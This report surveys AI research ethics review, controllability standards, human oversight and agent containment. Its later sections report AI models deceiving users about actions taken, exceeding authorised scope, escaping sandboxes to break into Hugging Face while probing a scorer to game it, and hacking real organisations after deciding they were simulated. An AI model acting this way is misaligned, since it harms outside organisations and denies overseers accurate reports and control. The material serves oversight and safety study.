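Conferences can influence anyone who wants to publish, including people who never apply for a grant. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, introduced ethics review in 2020. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) describes how authors had to submit a statement on the broader impact of their work, which did not count towards the page limit. Technical reviewers could flag papers that worried them for designated ethics reviewers to examine.

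Other venues adopted parts of this system. According to *Atomist or Holist?* (2022), the computer vision conference CVPR "strongly encourages" authors to discuss the consequences of their work but does not require it. At ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers on language technology, the *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* let editors flag a paper early in the process and reviewers flag it later. Both must give a reason.

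NeurIPS now has a Code of Ethics that covers harm during research and wider effects on society and the environment, and that informs a checklist for submissions. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) says it does not publicly label the papers it sends for ethics review, and that authors see the reviews without the reviewers' names. If a paper is accepted, its authors can choose to publish its ethics reviews. In some past cases, the conference gave authors detailed guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit.

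By the time a conference reviews a paper, the team has usually collected the data, trained the model and run the experiment. The conference can ask for changes to the paper or refuse to publish it, but it has no power over the research itself. Refusing publication may also do little to contain a model that the team has already put online.

*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences* cites an early analysis of 35 of the 2020 statements, taken from papers that authors had posted before the conference published its proceedings. The analysis identified possible limitations, but the sample was too small and self-selected to show how common they were. Official information about papers rejected on ethical grounds was limited, so it is hard to tell how often review changed the outcome.

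### China's review measures

China legally requires ethics review for some AI projects, in companies as well as universities. The *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023), issued by the Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other bodies, set general rules for all fields. The industry ministry and other agencies published draft rules for AI in August 2025. They adopted the final version on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology adopted trial measures for ethical review*, and published it in early April. The AI rules are in force, although they are still called "trial" measures.

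The AI measures, available in English in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, apply to research and development that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. The project leader applies to the organisation's own ethics committee, or to an outside service centre if it has no suitable one. The measures refer back to the 2023 rules, which require a committee only where an organisation's AI research touches on ethically sensitive areas, although Geopolitechs suggests in its introduction that every AI developer must have one.

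A committee needs at least seven members, with expertise that includes AI, ethics and law. At least five must attend a full review, and two-thirds of those present must agree on the decision. The applicant describes the algorithm, the data, the tests and the expected users, and submits a risk assessment with an emergency plan. Among other things, the committee asks whether users can control the system and intervene in its operation, whether the team discloses how it works, and whether logs make its development and use traceable. The Advisory Board had treated controllability and transparency as research goals, but here applicants must answer questions about them.

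The committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, send it back for changes and another review, or refuse it. It checks most approved projects at least once a year, and can suspend or end a project if the risks change. The committee has much more power than the Stanford panel or a conference.

Three types of project also need re-examination by outside experts:

- systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health;
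- models, applications and systems that can influence public opinion or mobilise people;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings where safety or health is at risk.

For these projects, the organisation's committee does its own review first. A local or national authority then appoints a panel of at least five experts from outside the committee to check whether the committee's opinion was lawful and reasonable. The experts have another 30 days to do this. The committee makes the final decision based on their opinion, and then normally checks the project at least every six months.

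A project may not need the expert stage if it already falls under China's registration or approval rules for generative AI, recommendation algorithms or synthetic media, and those rules cover ethics. In its April 2026 explanation of the measures, the industry ministry said this exception was meant to reduce the burden on companies. It could exempt many commercial chatbots from expert re-examination, including some that can influence public opinion.

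It is too early to know how well the system works. In May 2026 the industry ministry launched a pilot in selected regions to help set up committees and explore using service centres, as Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reports.

### How review fails

Applicants can easily fill in a form without thinking. In early Stanford statements, researchers often named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely. Bernstein and colleagues therefore added the second part of the statement, which requires applicants to say what they would do about the risk. In 14 of the 35 seed proposals, applicants also mistakenly discussed matters that belong to the IRB, such as consent and data security. Researchers asked for more examples and more specific questions, but one warned that too much help would make the statements "template-y". A list of common risks is probably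 still worth providing, as long as reviewers reject answers that could apply to any project.

Reviewers may also not understand the work. In Zhang Fan's article on medical AI, *AI与伦理* (2026), Liu Junrong, an ethicist at Guangzhou Medical University, says that review committees vary in ability and that their members do not know every new field. He recommends independent advisers where a committee lacks an expert. Reviewers also need to be willing to drop a bad question. The Stanford panel asked one team how it would share its findings on sea levels with nearby indigenous communities. The researcher explained that living close to an ice sheet did not make a community's sea level more likely to change, and the panel accepted the answer.

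The largest gap is in company research. If a company pays for its own work and publishes nothing, no university funder or conference reviewer examines it. Neither would normally see an internal test such as the July 2026 evaluation in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. China's measures cover companies, but the first reviewer is usually the company's own committee, which may find it hard to refuse a valuable project. The 2023 rules require the committee to include some members from outside the organisation, which is meant to protect its independence.

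Bernstein and colleagues suggest that a company could copy the Stanford approach by making new staff positions conditional on review. For an AI developer, withholding computing time until a project is reviewed might work better, because a large training run cannot start without it.

### Delay and academic freedom

Researchers have good reason to worry about delay, because a competitor may publish first. A Chinese project that needs expert re-examination could wait 60 days for the two reviews, and longer if either body asks for more material. At Stanford, nearly all the interviewees said they would not have time for a more burdensome process, although none wanted a shorter statement.

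The usual approach is to match the review to the project's risk. China allows two committee members to review low-risk projects and small changes to approved plans, and its emergency reviews should generally take no more than 72 hours. The Stanford panel cleared 25 of the 35 seed projects without asking the researchers for a response. A review that runs alongside a grant decision also adds less delay than one that starts afterwards.

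Academic freedom is a harder problem because nobody can reliably predict the social effects of basic research. A board that can stop a project because of those effects has a great deal of discretion, and could block work that is merely unpopular or embarrassing to the authorities. The Chinese criteria show how this might happen, since "public order" and "social value" can be interpreted very broadly. An editorial note to the English translation of the 2025 draft *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, from China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, describes one purpose of review as ensuring that technology does not undermine the "Communist Party-led social order".

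Defenders of review can reply that academic freedom has never included a right to impose serious risks on other people, and that a board can improve a project without choosing its subject. The Stanford record supports the second point, because the panel asked for changes and did not block anything, but it is weaker support for boards with a veto. A reasonable compromise is to let reviewers demand precautions and written answers, but refuse a project only for specific, serious harms, giving written reasons and allowing an appeal to somebody else. China requires reasons for a refusal, but the appeal goes back to the body that made the decision, and the applicant has only three working days to file it.

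### A risk statement for a study of AI persuasion

Suppose a university team plans to train an open-weight language model to change people's minds about a local road charge. The team would recruit 1,200 adults to exchange messages with the model, and would measure their opinions before the conversation, just after it and a month later. The Advisory Board thought that ethical discussion might be especially necessary where AI influences people's emotions, beliefs or behaviour without their knowledge.

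The table uses the Stanford headings. The study and both sets of entries are invented.

| Heading | Weak entry | Better entry |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to society | Persuasive AI could be misused, but this is unlikely because similar models already exist. | A campaign could use the trained model to hold thousands of conversations a day while posing as a local resident. Existing models can already do some of this, so the team will also test the original model to measure how much its training adds. |
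| Risk to groups | The sample will be diverse. | People who know little about the charge may be easier to persuade. The team will test for this, but will not publish a profile that would help a campaign to target them. |
| Risk to the world | The results will benefit democracies everywhere. | The model may also work in countries where the team has tested nothing and where campaigns face few rules. The team will not release its weights. |
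| Principles for the field | Researchers should use AI responsibly. | Anyone who makes a model more persuasive should also test a defence, and should correct false claims made to participants. |
| Design decisions | The team takes privacy seriously and has applied for IRB approval. | Half the participants will get a warning that the model is trying to persuade them; all will know that it is an AI. Two researchers will check 200 pilot conversations, and the main study will not start if more than four contain a false factual claim. |
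| Missing expertise | None. | Nobody on the team has studied election campaigns. An outside political scientist will read the plan before recruitment starts. |

The weak entry on society may be right that similar models exist, but it gives a reviewer nothing to check. The better entry makes the same argument measurable. The limit of four conversations is a judgment that a panel might want to tighten, which it can do because the team stated a number. Details of consent, payment and data storage belong in the IRB application.

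The team should send the statement to reviewers before training the model, while it can still change the topic, the model or the experiment. If the team did the work in China, the project would probably also need expert re-examination, because the model can influence public opinion.

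## Building a system that people can control, and testing it

Reviewers need a way to check whether people can control a system. In its 2017 comment on controllability, the Conference toward AI Network Society divided the work of keeping a system controllable into two stages. Before a system goes into practical use, developers assess the risks through verification and validation. Once it is running, people or other trustworthy AI systems supervise it and take countermeasures, such as shutting it down, when something goes wrong.

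The conference explained in a footnote that verification generally confirms formal consistency, while validation confirms "substantial validity". In practice, a team verifies a system by checking it against its specification, and validates it by checking whether it does what people need. Suppose a factory robot's specification requires the stop button to cut the motor within half a second. A robot whose button cuts the motor in 0.4 seconds passes verification, but it fails validation if the worker most likely to get hurt cannot reach the button.

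The conference gave two examples of risks to look for. The first is reward hacking, in which a system formally achieves its assigned goal without doing what the developer intended. For example, a cleaning robot that earns points when its camera detects no dirt could cover the camera, and a team that checked only the points would find nothing wrong. The second is that a system's outputs or programs may change as it learns during use, leading it to behave in unintended ways. Test results from before release can therefore become outdated.

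For the second stage, the conference encouraged developers to consider, as far as the technology allows, whether supervision and countermeasures are "effective". For example, a team that has built an off switch would still need to test whether it works.

In its comment on safety, the conference also distinguished between intrinsic safety, such as a motor too weak to injure anyone, and functional safety, such as automatic brakes. When a team can choose, intrinsic safety is usually better because it does not depend on a person or device reacting in time.

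### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European legislators made human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk systems. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people who do the overseeing must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
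- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

The supplier can build these measures into the system, specify measures for the customer to carry out, or both. They must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as facial images, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Legislators allowed exceptions to this rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

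Article 14 is stricter than the 2017 comment in requiring human overseers. It is also narrower, because it covers oversight only while a system is in use and gives no guidance on controlling an experiment. A weakness is that it requires suppliers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias but does not explicitly require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch.

Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery.

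The technical standard that should help suppliers comply is also unfinished. DIN, the German standards body, publishes the draft European standard on human oversight as part of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and set a deadline of 7 October 2026 for public comments. In the meantime, a team could use the guideline on Article 14 from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency.

### The vocabulary of ISO/IEC TS 8200

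Article 14 uses the term "safe state" without defining it. The most detailed set of definitions is in *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), known as TS 8200, a voluntary technical specification from two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC. The table applies the specification's main terms to a car that drives itself on motorways and hands control to a driver when it cannot continue.

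| Term | Meaning in TS 8200 | In the car |
|---|---|---|
| State | A stage or phase of operation, which internal parameters and observable characteristics represent | Driving itself; requesting a handover; under manual control |
| Safe state | A state that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control | Parked away from traffic |
| Controller | An authorised human or other external agent that performs a control | The driver |
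| Control point | A part of the interface where someone can apply a control | Steering wheel, brake pedal, off switch |
| Span of control | The set of control points available for a specific purpose | To stop: brake and steering, but not the radio |
| Engagement | A controller takes over a set of control points | The driver takes the wheel and pedals |
| Disengagement | A controller releases a set of control points | The software lets go of the steering |
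| Cost of control | Resources spent on a control, and its outside effects | Seconds lost, and the queue behind a braking car |

ISO/IEC set two conditions for controllability. The system must show the controller enough about its state for the controller to act, and it must accept the controller's instructions and change its state accordingly. A car with a frozen dashboard, for example, fails the first condition even if its brakes work perfectly.

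A system can be safe without working properly. ISO/IEC give the example of a credit system that blocks a loan because it wrongly predicted the risk of default, which is a failure but not necessarily an unsafe state. A system can also meet its specification exactly and still harm somebody. ISO/IEC count uncertain states as unsafe, so a team that cannot tell what its system is doing has to treat it as unsafe. The worst case is an "out of control state", in which the system cannot receive or execute instructions.

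Under the specification, designers should choose states that are meaningful, last long enough to test, are observable through tools such as logs, and have a defined way to enter them. But ISO/IEC acknowledge that nobody can determine all the possible outputs of a deep learning model in advance, so unidentified states can always exist. A team should therefore give the system a default action, usually stopping or asking for help, for situations that match none of the listed states.

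ISO/IEC also treat the part of a system that does the AI work and the part that makes it controllable as separate systems, with the control part acting as an external agent. This is good design advice, because a command that cuts off the model's computing power or network access does not depend on the behaviour of the component that may have gone wrong, unlike a message asking the model to stop.

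ISO/IEC describe controllability as a technical prerequisite for human oversight. ISO lists *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems*, an ISO/IEC companion document that extends TS 8200, as under publication.

### One transfer of control

Suppose the car is driving itself and the driver is reading. A barrier blocks the lane ahead, and the software cannot plan a way round it.

1. The car detects the barrier and changes state from driving itself to requesting a handover.
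2. It sounds an alarm, vibrates the seat and shows the reason on the dashboard.
3. The driver takes hold of the wheel and puts a foot on a pedal. The car uses its sensors to confirm that this is a person who is looking at the road, and not a bag resting on the wheel.
4. The software releases the steering and brakes. It does this only after the confirmation, so that there is never a moment when nobody has them.
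5. The driver works out what is happening and steers around the barrier.

The transfer is complete after the fourth step, although the car is still heading for the barrier. ISO/IEC define a transfer as a handover of control points, whether or not anyone then uses them. A log could therefore record a successful transfer one second before a crash.

If a change of state fails, ISO/IEC suggest that a system can return to its original state and either stay there or try again. That may be fine for a program that failed to save a file, but it does not help the car, which was originally driving towards the barrier. For each transfer, designers need to decide which state the system enters if nobody takes over, and in this case the car has to slow down and stop.

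### Whether there is enough time

A handover is safe only if the people and the machine finish their parts before the hazard arrives:

*detection + engagement + recovery of awareness ≤ time to the hazard*

The following numbers are illustrative. The car is travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), and the barrier is 250 metres away when it comes within range of the sensors, which leaves 10 seconds. The car takes 2 seconds to detect the barrier and raise the alarm. The driver needs 6 seconds to put down the book and take the controls, then another 5 to understand the situation. The total is 13 seconds, so the car reaches the barrier 3 seconds before the driver is ready to act.

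The car has to make up those 3 seconds itself by heading for a safe state while it waits for the driver. It has 200 metres left after detection. If it immediately brakes gently, at about 1.6 metres per second squared, it will stop just short of the barrier about 16 seconds later. The driver is ready after 11 seconds and can take over while the car is moving slowly. If the driver never responds, the car still stops. A stationary car in a motorway lane is only relatively safe, since another vehicle may hit it from behind.

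The calculation assumes that the driver takes the controls before starting to look around. If the driver can do both at once, the total may be as low as 8 seconds and the handover succeeds. A team should time the whole process with real people, because combining separate estimates can give a total that is too high or too low. It should also look at the slowest drivers, since an average of 8 seconds could include many people who need 12.

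UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems in cars, handles the problem in a similar way. After issuing a request for the driver to take over, the system keeps driving and may slow down. If the driver does not respond, it begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre" to stop the car, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the request, though it can start earlier after a severe failure. If an event is known in advance, such as the end of a motorway, the system must issue the request early enough for the car to stop before the event without the driver's help. The design therefore does not rely on the driver responding within 10 seconds. The driver in the example, who needs 11 seconds after the alarm, would just miss that limit.

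The time drivers need to take over from an automated car varies widely. *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds, but many of those studies tested urgent situations, in which people react quickly. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) tested 26 drivers in a simulator without any urgency, and their times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds.

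These figures mostly measure how soon a driver acts, which is easier to record than whether the driver understands the situation. In another simulator study, *Transition to Manual* (2014), Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after taking over. The example's estimate of 5 seconds for recovering awareness may therefore be too low. All three studies support giving the car a way to reach safety without the driver.

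### Testing the handover

ISO/IEC divide controllability tests into functional and non-functional. In software engineering generally, a functional test checks whether a feature does what it should, and a non-functional test checks qualities such as speed and reliability. A test plan for the car might include the following tests, with invented pass marks.

| Type | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
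| Functional | Create each condition that should trigger a request | The car makes a request every time |
| Functional | Rest a weight on the wheel with nobody in the seat | The software keeps control |
| Functional | Tell the driver to ignore the request | The car stops without help |
| Functional | Ask the driver to give control back to the car | The car accepts only where it can drive itself |
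| Non-functional | Time 200 drivers who are reading or typing | 95% are ready before the hazard |
| Non-functional | Overload the processor and disconnect a sensor | The alarm sounds no more than half a second late |
| Non-functional | Measure the cost of each handover to other traffic | No following car has to brake hard |

A pass mark of 95% allows for one driver in 20 not being ready. The plan is acceptable only because another test checks that the car can stop by itself, so a team that fails that test cannot make up for it with a better alarm.

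The number of trials matters too. If a stop function works 300 times in a row, the team can be about 95% confident that it fails less than once in 100 attempts. Dividing three by the number of trials without a failure gives roughly this upper limit on the failure rate. Showing that the function fails less than once in 10,000 attempts would take around 30,000 trials without a failure. Even then, the result holds only for conditions like those in the test, which is a serious limit if the system has states that nobody has identified.

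ISO/IEC also list retrospective validation, which a team could do by comparing records of real handovers with its earlier estimates. If drivers on the road take longer than those in the trial, the team should change the time allowance or the places where the car may drive itself.

### Whether human overseers catch mistakes

A person with enough time and a working override can still accept a wrong answer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested this with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. Half received the ordinary advice, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

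Doctors given the ordinary advice scored 84.9% on average and those given the flawed advice scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The trial had no group without AI, so some of the gap may reflect the loss of good advice rather than harm from bad advice. The result is still a warning for anyone who plans to meet Article 14 with a training course, because these doctors had far more training than most overseers are likely to get.

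Overseers can also adopt an AI system's biases. Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose between job candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations. Without the AI, or with an unbiased one, participants chose candidates of different races at similar rates. When the AI favoured one race, they followed its preference up to 90% of the time. An overseer who agrees with a biased system that often provides very little oversight, although the participants were not hiring for a real employer and the 90% figure comes from the most extreme conditions.

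A team that makes rejecting an AI suggestion more work than approving it should expect reviewers to approve more. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues gave 2,784 people AI suggestions to check in an annotation task. When participants had to correct the errors they flagged, they engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions. People who were sceptical about AI found errors more reliably than people who liked it.

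In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, examined 41 policies and argued that people cannot provide the oversight that most of them require. Such policies can make matters worse by letting agencies adopt flawed or controversial algorithms on the grounds that a person will check them. When an algorithm causes harm, the person overseeing it may be blamed despite having had little power over it. Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review.

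Overseers do sometimes succeed. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault made the software display some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong. They had experience and other information about each family, which many overseers lack.

Another reply to Green is that Article 14 does not treat human oversight as a substitute for a sound system. The same part of the Act sets requirements for data, accuracy and risk management, and legislators described oversight as particularly relevant to risks that persist despite those requirements. This answers part of Green's objection, but a supplier could still use oversight to excuse risks it should have removed. An expert interviewed in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*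 similarly warns that too many people perceive human oversight as "a panacea".

Neither reply answers Green's demand for evidence, but a project team can meet it by measuring the overseer as part of the system. Suppose an AI system makes mistakes in 5% of cases and its overseer catches 60% of them, leaving 2%. If the overseer also wrongly overrules 3% of the correct answers, this adds nearly 2.9%, for a total error rate of about 4.9%. The organisation has then paid for an overseer who barely reduces errors. A team that counted only the mistakes the overseer caught would miss this.

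### What changes with AI agents

Most of this framework suits a single machine with a clear set of controls and one task. But an agent that uses a computer may act faster than a person can follow, and in situations its developers never tested. A group may also run hundreds of agents at once.

The faster an agent acts, the more damage it can do before a person stops it. If an agent starts deleting the wrong records at 50 per second, and detection, engagement and awareness take the same 13 seconds, it deletes 650 records. The team will struggle to make a person react much faster, but it can limit the agent's speed, much as a weak motor limits a machine. At one deletion per second, the agent deletes 13 records, and if it moves them to a recovery folder first, none may be lost.

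People cannot review every action individually when many agents run at once. If 100 agents each take one action every 10 seconds, they take 36,000 an hour. A person who needs 30 seconds to examine an action can review 120 an hour, or one in 300. The team therefore has to reserve human review for actions that are hard or impossible to reverse, such as payments, publication and changes to permissions. Everything else needs fixed limits or automatic monitoring.

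The 2017 draft and ISO/IEC both allow another AI system to act as supervisor or controller, and at this speed there is often no alternative. But a supervisor built on the same model may make the same mistakes. One sensible arrangement is to let the automatic monitor pause an agent but allow only a person to restart it. A false alarm then delays the work, and the monitor can still miss a real problem, so the team should measure how often each happens. Some monitors also read the model's written reasoning, which is useful only if that reasoning reliably indicates what the model does.

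The more kinds of action a system can take, the harder it is to list its states or control points. The form-filling agent in the earlier example may have a browser, a user's password and an email account. Part of its state is outside the machine, in half-completed applications and messages awaiting replies. Stopping the program does not cancel a scheduled email or close a session on another computer. An emergency stop therefore has to cover the passwords, the network connection and any other processes the agent started, and someone on the team needs permission to cut them all off.

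Halting an agent is not always safe. If it stops after cancelling a person's old benefit claim but before submitting the new one, the person may lose money. ISO/IEC define an atomic operation as one that is guaranteed to be either performed or not performed. The team could make the change of claim atomic where the website allows it. Elsewhere, the team should have the agent submit the new claim before cancelling the old one, and define a safe stopping point as a saved draft that the user can finish by hand.

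A team can test these controls with copies of the websites and invented applicants. It should give the stop command at every stage of filling in a form, including in the middle of a submission, then check the accounts and websites directly, because the agent's own statement that it has stopped is weak evidence. The test should also cover the largest number of agents the group plans to run, since a command that stops one agent in a second may take minutes to reach 500.

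### A test that stopped a release

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, OpenAI had expected to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, where it would handle more complex tasks without human help.

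Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* quotes an interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described two ways the model was worse than its predecessor. It was more deceptive, and did not always tell users honestly which actions it had or had not taken. It was also worse at what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". It would continue a task without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

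These faults closely match the two conditions in TS 8200. A user who receives a false report of an agent's actions does not know the agent's state. An agent that exceeds its permissions is not carrying out the controller's instructions. Either fault would be serious alone, but together they are worse because a user is less likely to intervene when the report looks normal.

The model had improved in other respects and was less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and having it persist when it meets an obstacle. An agent that asks permission at every step is easy to control but not very useful, and its user may soon approve every request without reading it. Developers therefore need to test persistence and scope together, because improving one may damage the other.

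Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute had found that the earlier GPT-6 Astra also sometimes went outside its authorised scope in simulated tests, even after explicit instructions. The institute ran those tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it recognised that the tests were simulated.

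OpenAI's decision is good evidence that an internal test can have consequences, because the company gave up a finished product the day before its annual developer conference, where it has often announced new models. The decision is weaker evidence about the quality of the test. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the original report did not name the two evaluations in which the model did worse. Without the scores and the pass mark, outsiders cannot tell how far the model fell short or whether OpenAI would apply the same standard to a more valuable model. Before seeing the results, a team that wants others to trust its tests should write down the pass mark and who can refuse a release.

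OpenAI plans to investigate what caused the regression and continue refining the underlying model, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. It has also introduced a monitoring system for agents and stronger guardrails for its engineers' tests, Mint reports. These safeguards matter because cancelling a release does not remove a model from the developer's own computers, and many of the publicly known security incidents involved internal models that OpenAI never intended to release.

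## Containing experiments inside the laboratory

Early guidelines were based on the assumption that work in a closed, secure space endangers nobody outside it. The Conference toward AI Network Society relied on this assumption twice in its 2017 draft, first to exempt such work and again to recommend laboratories and sandboxes as places to assess risks. The assumption was reasonable for the systems of the time, such as a robot arm, which cannot injure anyone outside a locked room if it fails. An agent that can find and exploit flaws in software is harder to contain, because the sandbox is also software and may have flaws of its own.

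The exemption applies only while the space is secure, so on a strict reading it would not cover the escapes of 2026. But the developers thought their spaces were secure. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox, and Anthropic believed its test environment had no internet connection.

### The incidents disclosed in 2026

The best-documented case is the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was running an internal evaluation that asks agents to turn software flaws into working attacks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the model mainly responsible was a research model the company never planned to release, and the evaluation ran without many of the safeguards OpenAI applies to its products. Agents escaped their sandboxes, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers, where they took credentials and a limited amount of private data. They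 also gained control of part of an application run by a customer of Modal, another cloud platform.

OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate: two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, and they were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the scorer worked. The agents believed it would check how they had obtained each answer. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

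OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among the 198, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved. Test designers could remove broken tasks and give credit to agents that report them. Removing all 198 would be too crude, because some may be very hard rather than broken, and testers learn the most about a new model from those.

OpenAI also missed warnings. In late May one of its teams noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent taking part in unauthorised messaging. In early July heavy agent activity made an internal service fail. The security team repaired it and the evaluations resumed, but the people leading the response did not know how much the agents were communicating. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement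 without knowing who was responsible.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 of its past evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the testing company that supplied the environment.

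The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised this but continued, and accessed a database containing several hundred rows of a company's data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Early in its reasoning, it had written that this would be wrong on the real internet, but it then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026. An unreleased research model stopped when it realised it had broken into a real system. Anthropic sees a possible pattern of newer models behaving better, but acknowledges that three uncontrolled incidents are not enough to establish one.

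In another escape on 20 September, an OpenAI model in training reached the internet through a configuration error and queried a public chatbot. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that a monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes.

| Incident | Stage of the work | Outsiders affected | How the developer found it | Time to public disclosure |
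|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Evaluation, mainly of a model not meant for release | Hugging Face and a Modal customer | Security alert on 19 July | 2 days after the alert, 8 weeks after the first unauthorised internet access |
| Anthropic, from April | Evaluation with an outside partner | Three organisations | Review of old records on 23 and 24 July | 6 days after the review, about 3 months after the earliest incident; Anthropic began notifying victims 3 days before publishing |
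| OpenAI, 20 September | Training | A public chatbot service | Live monitoring | Within a week |

In August, Meta confirmed that its Muse Spark model had broken into another company's systems after a similar testing error, according to InfoCom. The news agency dpa-AFX names Google among the companies that later reported autonomous hacking, but gives no details. OpenAI's *Safety Systems* also lists the company's published findings on unauthorised model activity that affected Australian government websites.

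There are probably more cases. The first two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions, and Anthropic found them only because it looked. Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro of the security company SentinelOne says in Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) that there may be victims nobody knows about.

### What containment requires and what it costs

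The strictest form of isolation is an air gap, which leaves an experiment with no connection to outside networks. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI writes that it now considers it responsible to train frontier models, the most capable ones, without live internet access. It runs sandboxes inside virtual machines (simulated computers) and cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out. If those models are the most likely to find a flaw, this tests the barrier better than human inspection alone.

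An air gap is a minor limitation when a team trains an image classifier on a fixed set of pictures, but a much larger one when it tests a model's hacking ability. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, told Insurance Journal that testers need to get "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario". A model that does badly offline might do much better when it can look things up, and a developer who saw only the offline score could release it with too few safeguards. Lahav's argument is a good one, even though his company sells such tests and its own misconfigurations let models onto the internet.

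A team can recover some realism by using copies of websites and an imitation network. But a model that expects convincing fakes has less reason to notice when it has reached something real, as happened in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic thinks its models would probably have stayed off the internet if their instructions had made clear which systems were in scope. Such instructions take almost no effort to write and every team should give them, although some of OpenAI's agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and joined it anyway.

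Safeguards create a similar conflict. OpenAI found that models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT. Keeping these safeguards would make an evaluation safer, but the evaluation would no longer measure what the underlying model can do. Both companies therefore removed safeguards for their tests. Without them, a capability test needs stronger containment than the finished product.

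*Least privilege* means giving each agent, program and employee only the access the task requires. Anthropic had run its evaluations on machines with no route to its internal systems or customer data. This protected Anthropic but not the three outside organisations, so a team also has to consider what an agent could do to people outside the company. Reducing access takes engineering time. In mid-August, OpenAI still had a significant number of experiments with its Astra models paused until staff could move them to more secure systems, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

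Monitoring uses computing power that could otherwise go to research. OpenAI first uses lightweight detectors to inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. The detectors pass suspicious cases to AI investigators, which use more computing power and examine the model's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. A group with a fixed amount of computing power would therefore have to give up about one run in six to monitor the rest.

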